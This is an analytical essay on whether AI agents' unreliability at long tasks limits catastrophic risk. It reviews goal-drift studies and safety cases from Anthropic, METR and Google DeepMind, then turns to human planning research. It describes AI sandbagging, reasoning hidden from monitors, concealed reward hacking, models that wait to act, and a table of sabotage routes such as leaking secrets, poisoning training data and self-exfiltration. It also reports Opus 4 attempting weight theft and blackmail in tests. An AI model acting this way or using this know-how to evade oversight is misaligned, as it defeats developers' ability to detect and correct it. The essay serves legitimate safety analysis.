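Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment, with the same pressure, on seven newer models or versions of models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 rounds. GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, did drift.

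The newer models were easier to mislead through their history. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of the others could identify the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Results also varied considerably between runs. In a second simulation, where agents had to order emergency room patients by whether they had insurance, most of the newer models recovered fully after inheriting a similarly drifted history.

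*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the text the agent is working with, from binding drift, in which the goal is there but the agent fails to connect it to the things it concerns. An agent that names the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks seems closer to binding drift. Its goal looks intact, and the failure looks like one of execution.

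Menon and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the hot-mess reading. After 15 rounds, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the version of Sonnet 4.5 that answers without reasoning first kept pursuing profit. In almost every run, the agent followed one goal or the other completely. The agents that failed pursued the wrong goal consistently, so a monitor that looked for erratic behavior would have missed them.

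Menon and colleagues wrote that agents' inability to pursue goals consistently over long contexts currently limits the risks from deception and manipulation. Agents that resist drifting from their goals would not have this limit, they wrote, and might also resist correction. Their own results suggest that the limit had already weakened by late 2025, at least for simple goals under mild pressure.

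### Goals that nobody wrote into the prompt

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that models had acquired in training. They asked models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, and a single scale of values predicted their choices better. The hot mess theory predicts the opposite, though choosing between hypothetical outcomes is much easier than pursuing one over a long task.

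Some evidence supports a weaker version of the theory. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. It tested the skills a task required one at a time, worked out how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task, and compared this with the model's actual performance. Most models fell short. This measure resembles Sohl-Dickstein's coherent share of ability. A model can therefore hold a goal steadily while using only part of its ability to pursue it, and it can become more dangerous without closing the gap.

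The drift experiments tested only goals that researchers had written into prompts. Arike and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, because a goal acquired in training would be more concerning than one developers could read and rewrite. They cite experiments in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to, and they recommend testing whether goals acquired in training also drift.

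## Does failing at long tasks say anything about what an AI wants?

Researchers have to infer any goal a model picked up in training from how it behaves. On long tasks, models have often failed. These failures are evidence about a model's goals only if models with different goals fail at different rates or in different ways.

### Two systems that fail alike

An inability argument leaves the question of goals open. On the philosophical definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites, a capability is reliable success if the system "tried", which doesn't settle what it would try to do on its own. There are therefore four possible combinations:

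| | Has dangerous goals | Has no dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Can finish long tasks** | Could carry out a long harmful plan | Could carry one out but wouldn't try |
| **Cannot finish long tasks** | Fails long tasks | Fails long tasks |

The two systems in the bottom row get the same test results. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what this means for a developer who wants to know which of them it has built:

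P(dangerous | fails) = P(fails | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(fails)

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% belief that the system has dangerous goals, and that a system of either kind fails a long task with probability 0.95. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) After watching the system fail, the developer should believe:

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.95 = 10%

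If dangerous and harmless systems fail equally often, the failure rate cancels out, so the estimated chance that a system is dangerous would be the same at 50% or 99%. Even if dangerous systems always failed, the estimate would rise only to 10.5%, because harmless ones fail nearly as often.

Failure at long tasks would be reassuring if dangerous goals tended to come with skill at those tasks. If dangerous systems failed only half the time, a failure would lower the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 5.5%. The scores of the Qwen reasoning models are slight evidence that the two are linked, though steady goals and skill at long tasks did not go together in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

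Suppose the developer's next model fails only 20% of long tasks. If the developer still puts the chance that it has dangerous goals at 10%, the chance that it has such goals and would complete a given long harmful plan rises from 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) to 8% (0.10 × 0.80). The earlier models' failures gave the developer no evidence about the new model's goals.

*VirtualCrime* (2026), which had models act as attackers in simulated crimes, draws the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual turns almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to cause excessive harm. Choosing a model as safer because it scores low on dangerous abilities does not change its tendencies, and further training or a better scaffold could bring them out.

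### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general problem of working out what an imperfect agent wants. They split an agent into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and weaknesses. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

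A man who loses every game of chess may want to win and play badly, want to lose and play well, or not care about the result and move by habit. There is a proof that watching more games won't settle which is true, even for an observer who can already predict every move.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, doesn't identify an agent's goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants to lose and pursues that goal well" is about as simple as "wants to win and pursues that goal badly". They concluded that an observer needs extra assumptions about the agent's goals or reasoning, which behaviour alone can't supply. People seem to share many such assumptions about each other,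 since they often agree on who is behaving irrationally.

Failure can reveal a lot about an agent's goal if the observer makes the right assumptions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that 18-month-old children will help an adult after watching the adult's plan fail, so they must have understood what the adult wanted. The paper models an agent that can put only limited effort into planning, so it plans a little, acts, and then plans again. An observer who allows for those limits can recognise the goal behind a bad plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also allows for agents that confuse their goal with a similar one or do something they hadn't planned. Both models assume that the agent is pursuing its goal while the observer watches.

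### Looking for botched attempts

A weak system that acts on dangerous goals should leave botched attempts behind. Anthropic used this reasoning to claim that Opus 4 would fail visibly if it tried complex sabotage. It is the best reason to think that a system's weakness can help a developer learn about its goals. The evidence is the absence of failed attempts to cause harm, rather than failure at assigned tasks.

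To continue the example, suppose that a weak system with dangerous goals would get through months of testing and use without anyone seeing an attempt with probability 0.2. For a harmless system the probability is 0.99, because even a harmless one occasionally does something that looks like sabotage. If nobody has seen an attempt, the developer should now believe:

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.911 ≈ 2%

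That is a large drop from 10%, but it depends on the system being weak. If a more skilled system could hide its attempts with probability 0.8, the estimate would fall only to about 8%, so the argument weakens as systems improve.

What we can infer about an AI's goals also depends on how hard people have looked for harmful ones. Anthropic estimated that its own and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned objectives in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4's predecessor. Nothing they found suggested a viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was worried about. For Opus 4, the company also had automated monitoring of most internal use of its coding tool and complaints from staff and users.

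In tests that simulated extreme situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic was reassured that the model nearly always described these actions openly. The company reasoned that a model making many well-hidden attempts would also have made some half-hidden ones that reviewers could catch, but it found only obvious attempts across dozens of versions of the tests.

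How alarming such incidents are depends on how often harmless models produce them. In the example, only 1% of harmless systems would ever seem to make a visible attempt, so seeing one would raise the estimate from 10% to about 90%. If 30% did so under extreme tests, the estimate would rise only to about 23%. Anthropic took a view closer to the second case, because it thought the bad goals came mostly from the test situations and didn't carry over to ordinary use.

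### A system that waits

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system would try to pursue its goals. A system that knows it would fail may instead wait until its chances improve. If such a system has a 0.9 probability of going undetected, then detecting nothing lowers the developer's estimate that the system is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

A developer won't know which kind of dangerous system to expect. If half of them would wait and half would try at once, a dangerous system would have a 0.55 probability of going unseen, and months without an incident would lower the estimated probability of danger to about 6%. But about 82% of the dangerous systems that go unseen would be the ones that wait.

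In 2025 Anthropic thought that waiting would require its models to do complex reasoning and understand their own situation implausibly well. In its 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that nobody could use the lack of warning signs to argue that all future models will be safe. The argument works only for a model that was trained similarly to a widely used predecessor and is not dramatically more capable.

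An AI that waits to act on a dangerous goal needs that goal to be stable, but it doesn't need long-horizon coherence, because holding back takes no steps that could go wrong. A model usually starts each conversation without memory of the others, so every copy has to have the same goal and separately decide not to act on it, even in tests designed to tempt it. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was too unreliable to do this every time.

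### Does the system know it would fail?

A system that waits because it expects to fail must have some idea of what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success at programming tasks, and every model overestimated it. In one experiment, models worked through about 500 real software bugs and gave a new estimate after each action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a larger gap when agents judged work they had already done. Gemini estimated that it had succeeded 77% of the time, but it had succeeded only 22% of the time.

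Overconfidence strengthens the argument from botched attempts, since a system that wrongly expects to get away with sabotage is more likely to try it and get caught. But another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments suggests that a system could learn to hold back without judging its own abilities accurately. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and taking $1 for a failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

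GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no money. As its failures accumulated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts, only about half the time by the fifth one, and earned more. Yet it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. It remained overconfident, but it was averse to risk, so a modest loss of confidence made it turn down many more offers.

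In deployment, a model usually wouldn't remember failures from earlier conversations, so this kind of caution would have to come from training or notes. Barkan and colleagues concluded that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but that it could improve rapidly. They tested models on ordinary programming tasks, and had to switch off the models' reasoning in the first two experiments. They suggest repeating the work on tasks in which a model tries to get past a monitor, which would be much closer to the decision a saboteur faces.

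### Pretending to be weak

A model might also fail long tasks on purpose. It would then belong in the top left of the table but look like the systems in the bottom row, like the chess player who wants to lose.

Besides the gradual improvement from one model to the next, Anthropic gave two other reasons to think that Opus 4 wasn't sandbagging. Anthropic had trained the model hard to be reliable, which would make it difficult to keep faking unreliability. The model would also have had little to gain, because its unreliability greatly limited how widely Anthropic used it and how much access it got. A model looking for opportunities to cause harm would do better to seem capable.

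METR disagreed with both reasons, though it classed the disagreements as minor. Anthropic hadn't described the reliability training, and if that training had focused on short tasks, a model could still have sandbagged on long ones. METR also thought a misaligned model could benefit from feigning weakness. The model could hide dangerous abilities, or mislead researchers about the longer trend, while it waited for larger training runs or a better opportunity.

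The two organisations are describing different strategies. A model that wants access now should seem competent, while one that expects better opportunities later might prefer to seem weak. Seeming weak works only if the model is still in use when the opportunity comes, or if a successor shares its goals, so it is less likely than seeming competent. But a developer can't rule it out because the model fails, since a model pretending to be weak would fail too.

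Sandbagging takes some skill if the score has to look natural. Suppose a model wants to get 50 out of 100 questions right. It believes it can answer 90 of them but can answer only 60. It tries to answer 50 of the 90 correctly and deliberately gets the rest wrong. Only about two thirds of its real attempts are right, so it scores about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for developers to detect it. Sandbagging is harder to detect on long tasks, because models already fail them so often that a model could fail all of them without standing out much.

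Developers have a few other ways to check whether a model is holding back. Anthropic said it would probably investigate if a model's skill at potentially risky tasks peaked early in the later stages of training and then slowly declined without a clear explanation. It also proposed giving a model the same tasks under two descriptions, one of which says the work will help limit the model or its successors. A lower score under that description would suggest the model was holding back. The company tried a small version of this on two later models but had no test sensitive enough to detect subtle sandbagging.

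### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4 mainly by reading the reasoning the model wrote during dangerous-capability tests, and found little sign of it. This method works only if a sandbagging model would write down its reasons. Opus 4's slips in SHADE-Arena gave Anthropic good reason to expect that the model would do so when attempting complicated sabotage.

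METR mainly disagreed with the 2025 report about simpler decisions. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its text. Training might teach a model to keep quiet about certain aims, just as people learn to avoid some subjects without having to decide each time. A model may also need little thought to decide to behave well during a test or to wait. So written reasoning is good evidence about whether a model has long plans for harm, but poor evidence about whether it is holding back.

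Some of Opus 4's training may have encouraged this. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The two organisations also disagreed about reward hacking. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught during training, and METR worried that this might have taught the model to cheat when it could and be careful about revealing it. To look for such concealment, Anthropic compared how often an automated checker flagged cheating when it saw only the model's reasoning and comments with how often it did when it saw everything, including the code. A model learning to hide its cheating should mention it less and less while still cheating, but the two rates moved together. METR didn't think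 it was clear that mentions would fall faster than cheating in such a model.

### Measuring tendencies separately

If failure at long tasks can't settle what a system wants, the developer's 10% has to rest on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model was trained. For its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 examine each reinforcement learning environment and score, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or very broad goals. No score exceeded 18, though the grading failed for a few environments and the grader was itself a Claude model. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. Slight changes to normal training didn't readily produce a model with one coherent bad aim. When they used heavier methods to give a model a hidden objective, it readily confessed until they trained it intensively not to. They did most of this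 work on models weaker than Opus 4.6.

Another source of evidence is direct measurement of an AI's propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) expects this to become more important as AIs' limited abilities prevent fewer dangerous behaviours. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said the science of measuring both abilities and propensities was at an early stage.

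*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a way to separate ability from tendency in test results. A system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people may do badly at a persuasion task, and its low score would look like a lack of ability. The paper's model estimates how much of each trait a system has from its performance on tasks that suit different amounts of that trait. Among systems with similar abilities, differences in traits such as risk aversion predicted differences in performance.

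*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends this method to more traits. Researchers can use system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimate its position from its answers. This tests whether the method can recover a tendency that the prompt openly gave the model, as the drift experiments did with goals. A tendency that a model hides is harder to measure. When *VirtualCrime* questioned its two Claude models after the simulated crimes, both often refused under the stronger questioning, though one had been much more inclined to excessive harm.

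## How long a plan would serious harm take?

The inability argument works regardless of a model's goals if every route to serious harm is too long for the model to complete. That depends on L, the length of plan that serious harm requires. Evaluators can't time someone carrying out a catastrophe as they can time a programmer fixing a bug, so the few published figures for L rest on judgement. Most of them come from METR.

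### The stated figures

The longest figure, one month, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which METR's researchers wanted to forecast when AI systems might be able to produce great economic value, or take catastrophic actions, on their own. They set the threshold at 167 hours, a month of full-time work, for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system that beats most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would necessarily surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

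Neither reason for choosing one month is about harm. One month is a loose milestone for general usefulness, since settling into a job can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, according to a source the researchers cite. They wrote that they couldn't rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes month-long tasks half the time, but they didn't claim that systems with shorter horizons are safe. That makes 167 hours a poor choice of L for a safety case.

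In November 2025, METR used 20 hours as the upper limit for OpenAI's models and judged this too short for either automated AI research or rogue replication.

METR's threshold for automated research is a more than tenfold speed-up, so a researcher would have less than six minutes to do what used to take an hour. METR thought that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. Agents would therefore have to work almost unsupervised to reach the threshold, and agents that fail half of their 20-hour tasks can't do that. METR also cited its early 2025 study, in which experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even though models at the time had horizons of about an hour.

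METR argued that rogue replication would require an AI system to be reliable at much more complex operations than METR's test tasks, because people would be trying to stop it. The system would have to pay for its own computers while avoiding the police and fraud investigators.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither gives a number of hours. METR got 20 hours from its projection of OpenAI's progress, and then asked whether that would be enough. The figure is therefore a lower bound on L, and the true value could be 25 hours or 2,000. The agents that METR assessed in the spring of 2026 could do weeks of work on some projects but lacked the skill to withstand opponents, a skill that a length in hours doesn't capture well.

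METR has not estimated how long a plan sabotage inside an AI company would take, but it has remarked that an hour of reliable work would probably be far too little. METR suggested that Anthropic make its claim about concealment more precise by stating the length of task that Opus 4 couldn't complete while hiding its reasoning. That figure would have been close to an L for secret plans. Anthropic instead rated each route to catastrophe by frequency, which is how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, which is how difficult the hardest single action would be. Neither rating measures length, since a very difficult action can take only minutes.

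OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise one of its serious threat scenarios, such as a cyberattack. It gives no figure, so L is however long the attack takes. OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research category, which it studies but doesn't formally track, because it considered the threat scenarios too immature. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that autonomy was emerging rapidly and belonged among the tracked dangers.

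OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, on the grounds that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This threshold concerns what a model can do unaided, regardless of how long the work would take a person.

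Any future figure for L will also have to be in the hours a newcomer would need, because METR's scale uses that unit. Newcomers can take much longer than people who already know the work. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

### When one action is enough

Anthropic's 2025 evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions, and leaking company secrets is the clearest example. Anthropic judged that leaking information Opus 4 already had access to would take little sophistication or sustained effort. It hoped the model's clumsiness would still offer some protection, because agents often struggle with unfamiliar tools and an early attempt would probably fail visibly, but it considered this only a weak obstacle.

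Leaking documents takes few steps, and a model that fails at nine leaks out of ten still succeeds at one. Unreliability therefore offers little protection, and most of the reassurance has to come from the model's goals. In a small Anthropic test, Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it leaked nothing in 110 runs (ten in each of 11 scenarios). A model that leaked in 1% of such situations would still pass this test about a third of the time (0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33).

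Larger harms can also follow from a single action. Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company claimed that a model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans to do so. It based this partly on the grounds that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm.

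*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two counterexamples from six outside reviewers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The damage in both cases required access to a privileged system and a failure of the ordinary checks on it, but not stealth.

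Neither case required a long plan either, so both count against premise 1 as well as Google DeepMind's claim about stealth. How much depends on what qualifies as serious harm. Google DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount of money. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimated British losses from the CrowdStrike outage are 1% of $200 billion, the low end of that range.

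Both cases were also accidents. A saboteur could look for a damaging change instead of stumbling on one, but would have to get it past people who might be suspicious. Everyone also noticed the accidents almost at once, and engineers knew what to repair once the computers had crashed. The cases are good evidence that a single action can do a billion dollars' worth of damage, but much weaker evidence that it can cause an irreversible catastrophe.

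They also show that L depends on what the agent already has. In an invented example, an outsider needs 200 hours to gain control of a company's update system and one hour to misuse it. L is 201 hours for the outsider and one hour for an agent whose job is to send out the updates. A company can therefore shorten L by giving an agent more access, without changing the model. The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, including the people who run Android, Chrome and Search.

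### Distant aims and short steps

Someone saving for retirement may pursue an aim forty years away with a bank transfer that takes two minutes a month. An AI system could likewise pursue a distant aim through short actions alone. How the steps depend on each other matters more than how long each one takes.

Suppose a harmful project has 50 short steps, and the system succeeds at each with probability 0.95. If every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the project is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each step does some damage by itself, the system will still do the damage of 47 or 48 steps on average. Only the first kind of project needs long-horizon coherence. By METR's rule for measuring tasks, L for the second kind is the length of one step.

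Anthropic's example of a project with independent steps is a model quietly doing poor work on safety research. The model might write faulty code, report false data or pursue unpromising ideas whenever it has an easy chance. Each act is simple, but to cause a catastrophe the model would have to do such things very often while keeping its error rate close to its rate on other work. At the time, Anthropic thought such a model could at most triple the time needed to build a particular experiment or safeguard, because people took part in every critical stage of the research. It expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work.

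This route instead requires a stable goal, because the same aim has to recur across thousands of separate sessions. That is why Anthropic relied most on the model's lack of dangerous goals for the routes that require frequent misbehaviour. Monitoring also works better against these routes. If each act has a 1% chance of exposing the system, the chance of at least one exposure is about 40% after 50 acts and over 99% after 500.

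A plan can also extend beyond the system that starts it, so no single system has to carry out all of it. All nine of Anthropic's routes end in something short of a catastrophe, such as a hidden weakness in the company's code, that could make a later catastrophe more likely. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case likewise described routes in which one model weakens a company's defences and a more capable successor takes advantage. For this to work, the earlier system has to leave something that its successors can find and people can't, and the successors have to share its aims or happen to benefit. Anthropic rated this kind of sabotage as highly complex.

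### Does planning far ahead give AI a decisive edge?

A related question is how much an AI system would gain from long-term planning. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argued that it would gain less than many people fear. They reasoned that small errors in what a planner knows now grow into large errors about the future, so beyond some point extra intelligence hardly helps. If so, people using AI tools built for short tasks could compete with an AI that has long-term aims. As evidence, they noted that company chief executives score only moderately above average on tests of cognitive ability.

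Critics disputed both the reasoning and the evidence. One commenter pointed out that the argument from unpredictability suits systems that stay within a fixed range, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range, so a patient planner could keep accumulating them. Critics also noted that some chief executives consistently get better results than others, and that test scores may stop being informative at the top, where people differ in talents such as charisma and business sense. Another commenter cited a well-known study of Swedish data, which found that chief executives with higher cognitive ability tend to run larger companies, but that the effect isn't very large. This commenter was also uneasy about the data, in which chief executives scored lower than an estimate for American managers in general.

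If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI system loses little by being unable to plan far ahead, and this is true of dangerous systems too. A takeover by a brilliant strategist would then be less likely, but limited long-horizon coherence would also be a less important safeguard.

The most detailed reply assumed, for the sake of argument, that an AI might be no better than people at long-term planning. Its example was a business that uses AI to write its software and trains the AI on how well the software seems to do. That training rewards good code, but it also rewards tampering with logs, faking user reports and hiding evidence of trouble. A system could do all of this with short-term skills alone. METR has since found agents deceiving people to appear to have finished a hard task, a mild version of the same behaviour.

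The commenter worried more about the effects of training the tampering away. Suppose that, of 100 systems, 95 care only about their current task and five have long-term aims. The 95 tamper whenever they get a chance, the developer discovers this weeks later, and further training removes the behaviour. The five behaved well all along because they cared about what would happen after the developer discovered tampering, so training selects for long-term aims even though the developer wanted a system for short tasks. The commenter put the chance of serious trouble from tampering at about 40% if developers kept using roughly the same methods, and called the number a wild guess.

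The same commenter described how deception could begin during training. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to hide anything from its trainers unless hiding it raises its score. But one that cares about what happens after training has a reason to score well whatever its long-term aim, because training might otherwise change that aim. This doesn't require much skill at long plans, since the system only has to understand its situation well enough to do what its trainers reward. The commenter gave such deception about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple measures wouldn't fix.

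Edelman answered that businesses would have strong reasons to deal with tampering, because a dishonest AI harms the company that uses it, much as a dishonest employee does. He also thought that systems secretly waiting for their chance would undermine the essay's case only if training produced them very consistently. His opponents replied that companies would be tempted to train away only the visible misbehaviour, and that even occasional deception would leave developers unable to tell which systems they could trust.

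Neither side had much evidence in 2022, and the percentages are one person's guesses. But the reply identifies a gap in premise 1. A system with modest planning skills could tamper with the monitoring people use on it, which could let it keep operating until a larger opportunity appears. Such a plan would take a long time without requiring many steps.

### Which routes need long-horizon coherence?

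The table covers Anthropic's nine routes and three others. Anthropic gave the ratings for Opus 4 in 2025, and the judgements about coherence are inferences from each route's description.

| Route | Acts required, as rated by Anthropic | Needs long-horizon coherence? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a developer's secrets | Few, simple | No | Access to the information |
| Quietly doing poor safety research | Many, simple | No | The same aim in many sessions |
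| One damaging change to a widely used system | Not rated | No | Privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Partly | Subtlety, and the same aim in many sessions |
| Skewing the advice that reaches a government | Many, moderately complex | Partly | Very wide use by officials |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, highly complex | Partly, mainly to find the right moment | Good judgement and a way past review |
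| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models | Few, highly complex | Partly | Successors that can find and use them |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Depends on the act | Wide use in the developer's sensitive work |
| Copying itself outside the company and staying in operation | Few, highly complex | Yes, to stay in operation | Money, computers and a way to avoid detection |
| Running unmonitored inside the company for more than a few days | Some, highly complex | Yes | A way to avoid notice while using the company's computers |
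| Rogue replication, as METR defines it | Not rated | Yes, over 20 hours in METR's judgement | Skill against people trying to stop it |
| Making AI researchers over ten times as fast | Not rated | Yes, over 20 hours in METR's judgement | Very little need for human review |

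## How do people with limited persistence complete long projects?

Some routes to serious harm would require someone to keep a plan on track for weeks or longer. People often do this with ordinary projects, even though they forget things, lose interest and misjudge how long work will take. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped in the sixteenth century and finished it in 1880, following a medieval drawing of the west front. People manage this partly through habits and partly through how they organise work. If these methods can keep a plan going longer than any one person could, a long harmful project doesn't need a participant with a long attention span, and premise 1 becomes harder to defend.

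### Late and over budget

People commit the planning fallacy when they expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students estimated 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. They also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. That estimate averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met their own worst-case estimate. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

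In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they estimated when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work. Only 7% concerned their own past projects, and 3% what might go wrong this time. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction, the bias disappeared. So the students had the information they needed but rarely used it. The review of earlier research in *Backward planning* reports the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

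Large projects can miss their targets by much more. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Montreal's Olympic stadium got its retractable roof 13 years late. These are famous disasters, so they don't show how common overruns are. Poor foresight also may not be the whole explanation. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has compared the forecast and final costs of many transport projects, argues that promoters often understate costs on purpose to win approval, a motive Buehler and colleagues also mention.

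Both buildings were finished, however. A bad estimate shows that people can't foresee how a long project will go, but it doesn't show that they can't keep working on it.

### Deciding once

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explained why creatures with limited time to think make plans. A plan settles some questions early, so the planner doesn't have to keep deciding them. It also leaves the details until they matter. For example, a woman decides to write a history of her town within two years. She hasn't chosen the chapters, but she now has a reason to find out where the parish records are. She can also turn down a job abroad without comparing it with everything else she might do.

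Deciding to write a book helps a writer finish it only if she doesn't reopen the decision every time she has a bad morning. In Bratman's account, plans should be fairly stable, so people should normally leave them alone unless something important changes. But it is also a mistake to stick to a plan too rigidly, and she ought to reconsider if someone else publishes the same book. AI agents that persist with a failing approach make this mistake.

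Bratman explains why it is rational to stick to a plan, but people often fail to do so. The psychologist George Ainslie traced many of these failures to the way people value delayed rewards. In his experiments and other people's, value fell steeply over short delays and then more slowly, roughly following this curve:

Value = Amount / (1 + k × Delay)

The number k measures how impatient someone is. Suppose k is 1 per day, an evening off is worth 50 to a writer, and a finished chapter, available three days later, is worth 100. Ten days ahead, the evening off is worth 50 / 11, or 4.5, and the chapter is worth 100 / 14, or 7.1, so the writer plans to work. When the evening comes, the evening off is worth 50 and the chapter only 100 / 4, or 25, so the writer now prefers the evening off, despite having learned nothing new.

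One remedy is precommitment, which means acting now to limit one's own later choices. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrates it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) with a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. When he later begs them to release him, they row on. His resolve fails, as he expected, but the ship stays on course because the rope and the crew don't depend on his resolve. A person who has precommitted can't respond if circumstances change, and he has to know in advance which temptation to guard against.

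Ainslie described an alternative that doesn't depend on other people, which is to follow personal rules. A writer who treats tonight's choice as a precedent for every later evening is choosing between writing regularly and hardly ever writing. These rules are vulnerable to exceptions, because the writer can always decide that tonight is special. Buehler and colleagues found a similar habit when they asked students why earlier projects had run late. The students tended to blame temporary outside causes specific to that project, which gave them little reason to expect the next one to run late.

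### If-then plans

Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour less than it changes the intentions themselves. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. It measured the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour by only 0.36.

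An implementation intention is a plan that specifies when, where and how someone will act, usually in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". For example, someone who wants to study more might plan, "If I finish dinner on a weekday, I will open my notes." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such plans let a cue in the situation prompt the action, because the planner has already linked the two.

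*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests and found that if-then plans improved goal attainment by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The plans helped people get started, shield their work from distractions and give up on approaches that were failing.

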